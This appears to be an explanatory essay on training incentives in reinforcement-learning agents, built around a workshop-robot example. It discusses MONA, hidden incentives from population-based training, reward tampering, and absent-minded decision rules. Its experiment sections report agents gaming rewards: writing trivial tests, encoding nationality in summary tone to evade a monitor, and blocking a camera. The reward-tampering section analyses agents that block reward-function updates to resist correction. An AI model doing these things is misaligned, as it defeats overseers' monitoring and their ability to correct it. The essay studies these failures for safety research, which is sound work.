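An own-reward robot never gives up a reward now for a larger one later. Researchers at Google DeepMind propose a way around this in *MONA*. Their method trains each action on its immediate reward $r^I$ plus an approval $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In state $s$, the policy learns to choose

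$$\pi(s)=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\big(r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big).$$

The optimization covers only one step at a time, but the agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer thinks ahead when approving each step.

Suppose the workshop's overseer predicts that the second shift will earn 1 in the standard room and 3 in the rearranged one, and gives those amounts as approval for the first action. The ordinary method then scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the new method 0 + 3 = 3, so the robot rearranges the room. An overseer who wants the room left alone can withhold approval from the new method, and the robot will use the ordinary one.

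A critic trained on second shifts would give the same scores of 2 and 3, but it would learn them from $R_2$. If the rearranged room began to yield more reward for an unforeseen reason, the critic would learn this, and its new scores would influence the first decision. With MONA, the first rule changes only if the overseer changes the approval. This is why the method requires approval that doesn't depend on observing the action's results.

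In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The theorem in *MONA* shows that a MONA agent's action has one only on the immediate reward, the approval and the state that the action directly produces. Later rewards aren't among the action's utilities, and no path leads from them to any of those utilities.

An agent's incentive to influence the state its action directly produces can matter. In the workshop, the first action directly produces $S_2$. If the overseer inspects the room after the shift, there is a path from $D_1$ through $S_2$ to the approval, and the robot may have a reason to make the room look good. There is no such path if the overseer judges the first action from $S_1$ and $D_1$ alone.

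How much reward MONA gives up depends on the overseer's approval. If the approval equals the expected later reward under an optimal policy, MONA also finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected later reward under some expert's policy, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state, because it picks the best current action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. Real overseers will fall short of these ideals, and an agent trained this way is unlikely to learn excellent plans that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert Go players at first. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

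### The MONA experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in how far back they credited rewards to earlier actions. Two of the environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for validity and correctness. It then wrote code and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the code passed. The model was instructed to act as a bad programmer because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve.

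After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent received less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The result held across ten random seeds per method. The first step's reward did not favor thorough tests, so the MONA agent had no incentive to write them, but it also had no incentive to make the tests easy.

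**Judging loan applications.** The model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

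The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh applicants. Changing the nationality in the applications while keeping the correct answers sharply reduced this agent's reward. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4 with or without the change. Each method was run with five seeds.

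The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hidden signalling. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention it before this training.

They also gave the summaries to a frozen copy of the model to see whether the two steps had adapted to each other. Early in training, the frozen copy did nearly as well as the agent itself, so the first step was mostly exploiting how the model already responded to summaries. Later the agent did better than the copy, because its two decision rules had adapted to each other. An analysis that held the second rule fixed would not have shown this.

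The third environment is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, so it can get more reward by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. For the approval, the researchers calculated the expected later reward of a policy that behaves as intended, and in some runs they added random noise.

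With a horizon of one step, the agent didn't block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more common. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without blocking. When training started from a neural network that always blocked the camera, MONA removed that behavior. The method therefore changes what training rewards, rather than only making the agent less likely to discover blocking.

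Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the neural-network results that the researchers released. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The figures for MONA were 0.0% and 99.9%.

A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried taking turns but went back to bidding competitively, which they also did under MONA. The evidence for runs of more than two steps therefore comes from the grid, where the researchers could compute ideal approval exactly.

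Horizons between one step and the whole run are harder to analyse. Suppose the workshop had three shifts and each decision's utilities were its own reward and the next one. The first decision would have utilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the second would have $R_2$ and $R_3$. $R_3$ isn't a utility of the first decision, but it shapes the second decision's rule, which affects $R_2$. The first decision's rule can therefore adapt to a reward beyond its horizon. *MONA* notes this coupling and expects it to be more benign than optimizing for the full run, though its effects are hard to predict.

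### Influencing the approver

MONA removes the agent's incentive to make later approvals more likely, but not its incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well. The agent can also exploit a flaw within a single step. In the programming task, it could have written code at the second step that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Designers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and a stronger agent may require smaller ones.

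How the overseer arrives at the approval matters just as much. *MONA* ranks six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward.
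5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers expect that the second method will often be the right choice, and they used it in the main experiments. The third method can fail even without observing any outcome. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it works.

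When a version of the fourth method was tested on the loan task, a frozen model made the decision and its reward served as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries so that the frozen model would act on it. The diagram shows why, since it now has a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. Training only one step at a time can't remove an incentive that is part of the approval.

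Heath tried approval from learned classifiers, which are closer than exact calculations to what a real overseer might use. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour and another the probability of camera-blocking, and the agent's reward was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original neural-network experiments, and most of Heath's settings had a single random seed. It is still unclear whether longer training would produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

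### Outer loops that reveal hidden incentives

An own-reward diagram describes the updates made to each decision, but developers often optimize the result again in an outer loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this loop can bring back an incentive that the diagram omits. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data it will later face, as when a recommender changes its users' interests.

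They call an incentive present if acting on it would improve performance. A present incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to pursue it given enough capacity and training. In the workshop, the incentive to rearrange the room is present, but training on separate shifts hides it.

To test which algorithms keep such incentives hidden, they built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction is 0 for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the learner's squared error now but makes its next task easier.

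The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. An agent that always defects settles at −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates settles at 0. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should ignore the next reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

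Ordinary gradient descent almost always passed the first test, and REINFORCE almost always passed the second. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the loss and rewards were unchanged, the learners then often failed both tests, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

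The same could happen in the workshop if an engineer trains twenty robots on separate shifts and then copies those that earn the most over both shifts. A robot that happens to rearrange the room and then uses the new method earns 3, while the others earn 2. The engineer copies that robot, although no update rewarded it for rearranging the room. The own-reward diagram represents the updates correctly but omits the engineer's choice, which needs its own decision node with both rewards as utilities.

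Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared the learners after every step, so a longer time horizon isn't the only cause. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it tends to have a higher reward than one that usually defects. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop instead, cooperation appeared only if the loop added up rewards over more than one step.

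Q-learning could fail without any outer loop. The agent doesn't observe its previous action, but it usually repeats it, so it mostly sees the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) and for defecting after defection (−1/2), and cooperating looks better. With a special starting point, including an invented memory of a bad result from defecting, the agent kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even with a discount factor of 0. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

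Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of each sacrifice. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most settings, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners. The remedy didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and by more. The researchers had built such changes into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can amplify them.

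Later research has studied much larger learners. *MONA* cites work from 2022 and 2023 on recommender systems that tamper with their users, and 2024 demonstrations of reward hacking in language models. Its own programming experiment resembles a unit test for a language model, because the model had an incentive to write easy tests and acted on it under ordinary reinforcement learning but not under MONA. The researchers didn't tune their settings towards any particular result, so they applied little outer pressure.

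A developer who trains a language model one step at a time but keeps whichever version gets the most reward over whole tasks would be running an outer loop. Enough pressure from that loop could undo MONA, but nobody seems to have measured how much it would take in a language model.

### Reward functions that change during a run

A network's decisions can also need separate agents because its reward function may change during a run. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses $\Theta_t$ for the reward function installed at step $t$. An agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives may have an incentive to change $\Theta_t$, because a path leads from its action through the next reward function to the next reward.

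In their example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds, but the installed reward function rewards rocks. If the agent passes by the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also switch the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is to switch on the rewards for both rocks and diamonds and collect everything.

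One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent at step $k$ judge all future states by the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where $m$ is the last step. The agent then gains nothing directly from installing a more generous function. But if the function does change, its later decisions will serve a different aim from its earlier ones, so the diagram needs a separate agent for each step.

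The agent's attitude to such a change depends on whether it takes its later self's different aim into account. Suppose the workshop's owner plans to install a new reward function between the shifts, one that pays 1 for the ordinary method in either layout and nothing for the new method. During the first shift, the robot can block the update at a cost of 0.5. By its present reward function, the options are worth:

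| First shift | Counting the later self's aim | Ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the room alone, allow the update | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Rearrange it, allow the update | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Leave the room alone, block the update | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Rearrange it, block the update | −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 | −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 |

A robot that takes the later aim into account knows that after the update it would use the ordinary method even in a rearranged room, so it has an incentive to block the update. In the diagram, a path runs from $D_1$ through the second reward function and $D_2$ to the first agent's copy of $R_2$.

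A robot that ignores the later aim plans as if it would still choose the second action by its present reward function. Blocking the update then seems to lose 0.5 for no benefit, so the robot rearranges the room and lets the owner proceed. The plan fails because, after the update, the robot uses the ordinary method in the rearranged room, which is worth 0 by the original reward function. The diagram of what this robot optimizes has only one agent and no arrow from the new reward function to $D_2$, so it has no path through the update.

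Everitt and colleagues prove corresponding results under certain assumptions. An agent that ignores the later aim has no incentive to influence its reward function if two conditions hold. The function must not directly affect the environment, and the current function's evaluation of future states must not depend on which function is installed then. For an agent that counts the later aim, they also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the environment works. The only incentive such an agent can then have regarding the function is to preserve it. The first condition would fail if, for example, other people could inspect the function, and an agent might then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate.

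In the grid, the agent that counts the later aim avoids the user and collects rocks, and the agent that ignores it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Counting the later aim protects a good reward function from accidents, but people can fix a bad one if the agent ignores that aim. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may naturally count the later aim and Q-learning may naturally ignore it.

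They also describe agents that can plan for a correction without resisting it. One kind treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, the only way it has an incentive to influence the corrections is to make them more informative. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. The same incentive could lead a more capable agent to interrogate people forcefully about what they want, and an agent with wrong assumptions about how people give corrections might ignore a valid one.

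## Using one decision rule at every step

In a separate-agents diagram, each agent can choose its own decision rule. But if the workshop robot receives the same input in both shifts, its single network gives each action the same probability both times, regardless of which rewards training credits to each shift. A shared-rule diagram, also called stationary, represents this constraint by giving each decision its own node but requiring all of them to use the same decision rule.

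In the workshop as first defined, using one rule at every step does not reduce what the robot can earn. The robot earns 3 by using the new method in the standard room and then again in the rearranged room, and a single rule can prescribe both actions. The constraint matters when the robot should respond to the same observation with different actions at different times.

### One rule node for several decisions

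In the mechanised graph as Hammond and colleagues defined it in 2023, every decision has its own rule node. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) allows one rule node to have arrows into several decisions. Each arrow stands for an independent draw from the same distribution, so the decisions can turn out differently. If the shared rule makes the robot use the new method half the time in the standard room, the robot may use the ordinary method in the first shift and the new one in the second.

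Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same possible actions and the same possible observations. The workshop's decisions meet this condition, since each is a choice between two methods, made after seeing the layout. They would stop meeting it if the second decision also had an arrow from $D_1$, because a rule that takes one input can't be applied to two. Under perfect recall, decisions can't share a rule, because each has more observations than the one before it.

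Fox and colleagues use the rule nodes to separate two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent forgets an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, but has a distinct rule for each decision involved. An absent-minded agent can't tell whether it has already made a decision, and its graph has a rule node with arrows into more than one decision. For example, a forgetful robot in its second shift knows which shift it is in but doesn't remember which method it used in the first, while an absent-minded robot doesn't know which shift it is in. The ordinary diagram lacks the arrow $D_1 \to D_2$ in both cases, so only the mechanised graph shows the difference.

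By this definition, many trained policies are absent-minded. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents, in which the next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. Agents in such games often learn a memoryless, stationary policy, which maps the current state to action probabilities and ignores both the history and the time. Fox and colleagues point out that all of an agent's decisions then share one rule, with a new action drawn from it at each step, and the same is true of a single agent in a Markov decision process. Absent-mindedness isn't necessarily a handicap, because an agent that sees everything relevant in the current state may not need memory.

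The usual test for sufficient recall doesn't detect a shared rule, because it checks for cycles among an agent's rule nodes and a single shared node has no other node to form a cycle with. Fox and colleagues note that the definition relies on an unstated assumption that each rule node governs only one decision. A modeller who overlooks this may try to solve the decisions from last to first, which fails because choosing the rule for the last decision also chooses it for all the others.

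In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues draw the same situation without a mechanised graph. A single decision node represents the choice of rule, and it has an arrow to a separate chance node for each time the agent applies the rule. This diagram closely resembles the one with a single policy node, and neither can represent training that credits each step with a different reward.

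### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver in a bar plans the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. A driver who misses both spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and the driver won't remember whether one has already gone by.

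There are only two fixed plans. A driver who always exits gets off at the first exit and earns 0, and one who never exits earns 1. Choosing between these plans at random before setting out doesn't help, because the driver still takes the same action at both exits and never reaches home. The expected payoff is at most 1.

Randomizing separately at each exit does better. If $x$ is the probability of exiting, the driver gets home with probability $(1-x)x$ and reaches the motel with probability $(1-x)^2$, so the expected payoff is

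$$4x(1-x)+(1-x)^2=1+2x-3x^2.$$

The derivative $2-6x$ is zero at $x=1/3$, where the payoff is 4/3. Even a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25.

In the mechanised graph, one rule node with two arrows represents a driver who randomizes at each exit. To represent a driver who randomizes only once, Fox and colleagues add a decision with arrows into both exits. The value of this decision is the fixed plan the driver will follow. A network that samples an action at every step behaves like the first driver, while one that receives a single random seed at the start of a run and then acts deterministically behaves like the second.

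Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing can be strictly better than every fixed plan only if the agent is absent-minded, a result they trace to John Isbell in 1957. Without absent-mindedness, the expected payoff is linear in each action probability while the others stay fixed, so changing that probability to either 0 or 1, whichever is better, never lowers the payoff. An absent-minded agent uses the same probability more than once in a run, so the formula contains squares or higher powers. Randomizing is then strictly better if, for example, the only run with a positive payoff requires two different choices after the same observation, because no fixed plan can produce that run. In a longer example from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the expected payoff is $6c^2e$, where $c$ is the probability of continuing and $e$ the probability of exiting. Continuing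 with probability 2/3 gives an expected payoff of 8/9, compared with 0 for both fixed plans.

Memory loss in the everyday sense isn't required. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who has a perfect picture of every intersection but can't work out that the current one is the seventeenth. They also cite Isbell's reading of the decision maker as an organization that gives many agents one simple instruction. Isbell's reading describes a trained policy well, since training produces one set of weights that the policy then uses at every step.

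Much of the literature on the driver concerns a further puzzle. A driver who has planned never to exit might reason, on reaching an exit, that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving the highway is worth 2. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that this creates no paradox. Later work has developed the opposing positions into different equilibrium concepts for such agents. Gilboa (1997) objects to the model itself in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, arguing that a well-formulated problem never has two decisions on one path that the agent can't tell apart. The drawing with one decision node and several chance nodes satisfies this condition, because the agent decides only once.

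### The workshop with a shared rule

To make sharing matter in the workshop, suppose that in the second shift only, the new method also earns 3 in the standard room:

| | Ordinary method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Shift 1, standard layout | 1 | 0 |
| Shift 2, standard layout | 1 | 3 |
| Shift 2, rearranged layout | 0 | 3 |

As before, the robot sees the layout and not the shift, and the second layout is whatever the first action left behind.

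With separate rules, the robot uses the ordinary method in the first shift, earning 1, and the new method in the second, earning 3, for a total of 4. It has no reason to rearrange the room before the second shift, because the new method earns 3 in that shift in either layout. The result is the same whether training credits the first decision with the total or only with $R_1$.

**A shared rule trained on the total.** Let $p$ be the probability of the new method in the standard layout. The robot sees the rearranged layout only in the second shift, where the new method is clearly better, so it always uses the new method there. With probability $p$ it rearranges the room in the first shift and earns 0 + 3. With probability $1-p$ it leaves the room alone, earns 1, and then faces the standard layout again, where it earns 3 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The expected total is

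$$3p+(1-p)\big[1+3p+(1-p)\big]=2+3p-2p^2.$$

The derivative $3-4p$ is zero at $p=3/4$, which gives a total of 3.125. The fixed rules do worse, with 2 for $p=0$ and 3 for $p=1$. Solving backwards would have given $p=1$, because the new method is best in the second shift.

**A shared rule trained on each step's own reward.** Now the score for each action contains only the reward from the same shift. In the first shift, which always begins in the standard layout, the new method earns 1 less than the ordinary one. In the second shift it earns 2 more in the standard layout, but the robot meets that layout only with probability $1-p$. The average push on $p$ is therefore proportional to

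$$-1+2(1-p)=1-2p.$$

Training raises $p$ when it is below $1/2$ and lowers it when it is above, so $p$ settles at $1/2$, where the total is 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3. This rule does not maximize the first reward, which is highest at $p=0$, the second, which is highest at $p=1$, or their sum.

Randomizing at every step can do worse than following a fixed rule. With the payoffs as first defined, the same calculation gives a total of $2+p^2$. Tossing a coin in each standard-layout shift earns 2.25, while tossing it once at the start to choose between the two fixed rules earns 2.5. Always using the new method earns 3.

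### Influence without an incentive

The robot trained on each step's own reward rearranges the room in half of its runs, even though no update rewarded it for the layout it left behind. It uses the new method in the first shift because that method earns reward in the second, and the network can't tell the shifts apart. The robot therefore influences $S_2$ without having an incentive to do so.

Training on the total adds a real incentive. The push on $p$ splits into two parts:

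$$3-4p=\underbrace{(1-2p)}_{\text{own rewards}}+\underbrace{(2-2p)}_{\text{effect through }S_2}.$$

The part through $S_2$ is the second shift's payoff in the rearranged layout, 3, minus its payoff in the standard layout, $1+2p$. At $p=3/4$ the difference is 0.5, so the robot has a reason to rearrange the room. A robot with separate rules has no such reason under the same payoffs. Sharing a rule creates the incentive because the robot can tell from the rearranged layout that it is in the second shift, and can then always use the new method. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude notes and other memory aids from their model, but here the robot can use the room's layout as a memory aid.

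So sharing a decision rule can produce influence without an incentive, and it can also produce an incentive that an unrolled diagram with separate optimal rules wouldn't have. An engineer who sees the robot rearranging the room can't tell from that alone which has happened.

Retraining experiments can also mislead. Suppose an engineer lowers the second-shift payoff of the new method in the standard layout from 3 to 1.5 and retrains the robot on each step's own reward. The push becomes $-1+0.5(1-p)$, which is negative for every $p$, so the robot stops using the new method in the first shift. This change would show that $R_2$ counts for $D_1$ only if the second rule were held fixed while the first retrained, which is impossible when they are the same rule. The training code is better evidence here because it shows which rewards enter each decision's score.

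The same problem could affect methods such as *MONA*, which remove the incentive to earn later rewards but don't stop a habit learned at one step from carrying over to another. The overseer could discourage the new method in the first shift by subtracting $c$ from its first-shift score. The push is then $-(1+c)+2(1-p)$, which is negative for every $p$ only if $c$ is above 1. That penalty would also stop the robot from using the new method in the standard room in the second shift, reducing the robot's total to 2.

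### Which shared rule training finds

Finding the best shared rule can be much harder than solving separate decisions one at a time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the task in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* as maximizing a polynomial in the rule's probabilities. The polynomial's degree rises with the number of times the agent may use the rule in one run, and finding the global maximum is NP-hard. They built 61 test problems, and a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum finished only on tiny ones. They therefore look for first-order optima, which are rules that no small adjustment appears to improve. Gradient-based training can also be expected to find such rules.

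The workshop with changed payoffs has only one first-order optimum, $p=3/4$. The original payoffs can trap a learner if the layout is unreliable. Suppose again that the second layout matches the first action with probability 0.9. A robot with separate rules then earns 2.8. With a shared rule, the total is

$$2.2-0.3p+0.8p^2.$$

The best choice is $p=1$, which earns 2.7. The robot loses 0.1 because it can no longer use the ordinary method when the standard layout reappears. But the slope is negative below $p=3/16$, so a robot that starts by using the new method less often than that will learn to stop using it and earn only 2.2. With separate rules, the ordinary method becomes the rule for a standard room in the second shift, and trying to rearrange the room in the first shift then improves the total from any starting point.

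Value-based learners have a different difficulty when their observations hide part of the state. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan prove that Q-learning still converges in this setting if it explores with a fixed policy, but the values it learns depend on that policy.

In the changed workshop, Q-learning without discounting assigns the new method a value of 3 in the standard layout, because the method earns 0 and then 3 if used in the first shift, and 3 if used in the second. The ordinary method is worth 1 plus the value of the standard layout in the first shift, but only 1 in the second, so its learned value depends on how often each case occurs. If the robot tries the new method 20% of the time while exploring, the ordinary method's value settles at about 2.67, and the robot learns always to use the new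 method in the standard layout. If it tries the new method 60% of the time, fewer second shifts begin in the standard layout, so the ordinary method's value settles at 3.5 and the robot learns always to use the ordinary method there. These two rules earn totals of 3 and 2, both less than the 3.125 that a random rule can earn.

### When sharing constrains behaviour

Sharing a rule reduces performance only if two decisions can receive the same observation and would do better with different actions. If both decisions can occur in one run, the agent is absent-minded in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, which is narrower than Fox and colleagues', and the best rule may be random. If they occur only in different runs, the agent must still respond to both in the same way, but some deterministic rule is as good as any random one.

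Adding the shift number to the network's input would solve the robot's problem. The network could then use the ordinary method in the first shift and the new method in the second, and earn 4. The weights would still be shared, but the inputs would differ between shifts, so the same function could contain a separate rule for each.

A language model working through a task usually receives the instructions and everything it has written or read so far. This record grows with every step, so no two decisions in the run have the same input. One set of weights can therefore prescribe a different response at each step, and an unrolled diagram with a separate rule for each decision describes what the model could learn. Sharing weights constrains the decisions again if the software cuts off or summarizes the record so that different steps look alike, or if it starts a fresh copy of the model with the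 same prompt for each part of a task.

Developers may also remove information on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper mentions a driving assistant that has to judge a driver's skill but isn't allowed to store data about the person. It also mentions agents that run as several copies, none of which knows what the others have just seen. Their 2026 paper adds a medical system that deletes the records of people found to be unsuitable as blood donors.

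Safety tests in simulation are a case where sharing can help, because the test is informative only if the agent can't distinguish it from reality. In Langlois and Everitt's simulation experiment, the evolution strategy found a policy that behaved well under test and exploited a flaw in the real task. Suppose instead that the agent couldn't tell the two apart and exploited the flaw with probability $x$ in both. If we leave out the random reversals, an agent that chose the real task would lose 3 whenever it exploited the flaw in the simulation, and would otherwise earn 3 for exploiting it in reality or 2 for completing the task:

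$$-3x+(1-x)(2+x)=2-4x-x^2.$$

This falls as $x$ rises, so the best rule is never to exploit the flaw. The protection lasts only as long as the input doesn't reveal the test. Tewolde and colleagues note that some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests.

Clues about the step can also be imperfect. Suppose the robot in the changed workshop has a clock that shows the correct shift 90% of the time, with independent errors. Its best rule for the standard layout is to trust the clock. It then rearranges the room by mistake in 10% of runs and earns 3.72, compared with 3.125 without a clock and 4 with a perfect one. A small incentive to rearrange the room remains. In the second shift, the standard layout is worth 2.8, because the robot sometimes misreads the shift and uses the ordinary method, while the rearranged layout is worth 3.

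Even when the input identifies the step perfectly, the network has to learn to use that information. A small network may not be able to represent the difference between the steps. A larger one can, but it may at first generalize from one step to another.

A simplified model of this uses training on each step's own reward in the changed workshop, with a perfect clock. Suppose that every update to the log-odds of the new method in one shift also moves the other shift's log-odds by a fraction $k$ as much, and that both probabilities for the standard layout start at 0.2. The direct push in the first shift is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1) = −0.16. In the second shift the new method earns 2 more, and the robot meets the standard layout 80% of the time, so the push is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.256. The first shift's log-odds therefore change in proportion to

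$$-0.16+0.256k.$$

If $k$ is above 0.625, the robot at first becomes more likely to rearrange the room. Once the second shift's rule is close to always using the new method, its updates become small, and the first shift's rule moves back towards the ordinary method. With $k=1$ the two rules never separate, and training ends at $p=1/2$ as before. For any smaller $k$, the influence without an incentive is temporary, but a policy frozen early in training could still show it.

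The size of such spill-overs between the steps of a real language-model run has to be measured, and the literature on absent-minded agents doesn't cover it. For a model that sees its full history, a modeller can reasonably start with a separate decision rule for each step and attribute any remaining effect of shared weights to incomplete training.

### Long and endless runs

Shared rules are most natural for runs with no fixed end. Singh and colleagues cite the standard result that every finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. When the agent sees the full state and the run never ends, the future from a given state looks the same whenever the agent reaches it, so knowing the time doesn't help the agent choose.

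In the workshop with the unreliable layout, the effect of sharing one rule across shifts depends on whether the shifts end. Over two shifts, sharing lowers the robot's payoff by 0.1, because trying to rearrange a standard room is worthwhile in the first shift but pointless in the last. If the shifts continue forever with the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the robot should use the new method in every shift and in either layout, so knowing the time would not help. Starting from a standard room, this yields 24.3, compared with 23.14 for using the ordinary method once and the new method from then on. In long but finite runs, knowing the time can matter near the end but makes little difference earlier.

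The result depends on seeing the full state. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look identical to the agent. In one state, action A earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, where action B earns $R$ and moves it back. The wrong action in either state costs $R$ and leaves the agent where it is. With $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the policies compare as follows:

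| Policy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always acts correctly | 10 |
| Alternates A and B, from the worse starting state | 8 |
| Chooses A or B with equal probability each time | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, from the better starting state | −8 |

The gaps grow without bound as $R$ increases. The alternating policy does almost as well as one that observes the state, but it isn't stationary, because the agent must keep track of whether the current step is odd or even. A language model could do this using a visible record of its earlier actions.

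Memoryless policies can do better in practice than in this example. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, they can perform fairly well in many environments with hidden state, although Michael Littman proved that finding the best one is NP-hard.

Hidden state also makes it less clear what "best" means. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an optimal policy gives every state its highest possible value. Singh and colleagues show that when a policy depends only on the current observation, no single policy may do this for every observation. In one of their examples, making an action more likely after one observation raises the value of a second observation and lowers the value of a third. The modeller then has to specify how much each situation counts, for instance by fixing where runs begin.

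Modellers sometimes shorten a long run to a single repeating step with one state, one decision, one reward and the next state. If the diagram shows only the current reward, it contains no path from the decision through the next state to a later reward. The diagram therefore can't show an incentive to control the next state, even if training uses the total reward over the run.

A one-step diagram also doesn't show how often the agent faces each hidden situation, which depends on the agent's decision rule. In the changed workshop, the share of standard-layout decisions that occur in the first shift is $1/(2-p)$. Judged by the current reward alone, the new method loses 1 in the first shift and gains 2 in the second, so the two methods balance only when this share is 2/3. That happens at $p=1/2$, where training settled. If the robot always uses the new method, the share is 1 and the ordinary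 method looks better. If a diagram included the shift number as a hidden chance node and assumed that half of these decisions occur in each shift, the new method would look better.

To include this dependence, the mechanised graph needs an arrow from the robot's decision rule to the mechanism of the shift number. That arrow violates Kenton and colleagues' condition that only decision rules may adapt to other mechanisms, so the single-decision tests are not reliable on the shortened diagram. A diagram that shows both shifts doesn't need the arrow, because it generates the frequencies itself.

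## How the solution concept changes the incentives found

Two modellers can agree on the robot's graph, payoffs and reward links but disagree about its incentives because they use different solution concepts. One may assume that training finds the best policy, while the other assumes only that training stops once no change to a single rule would help. To compare these assumptions, we can use the workshop with its original payoffs and count both rewards for both decisions.

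It helps to have one number for the incentive on $S_2$. Suppose that in the second shift the robot uses the new method with probability $q$ in the rearranged layout and with probability $r$ in the standard one. The rearranged layout is then worth $3q$ on average and the standard layout $1-r$. Call the difference the layout gap:

$$G = 3q-(1-r).$$

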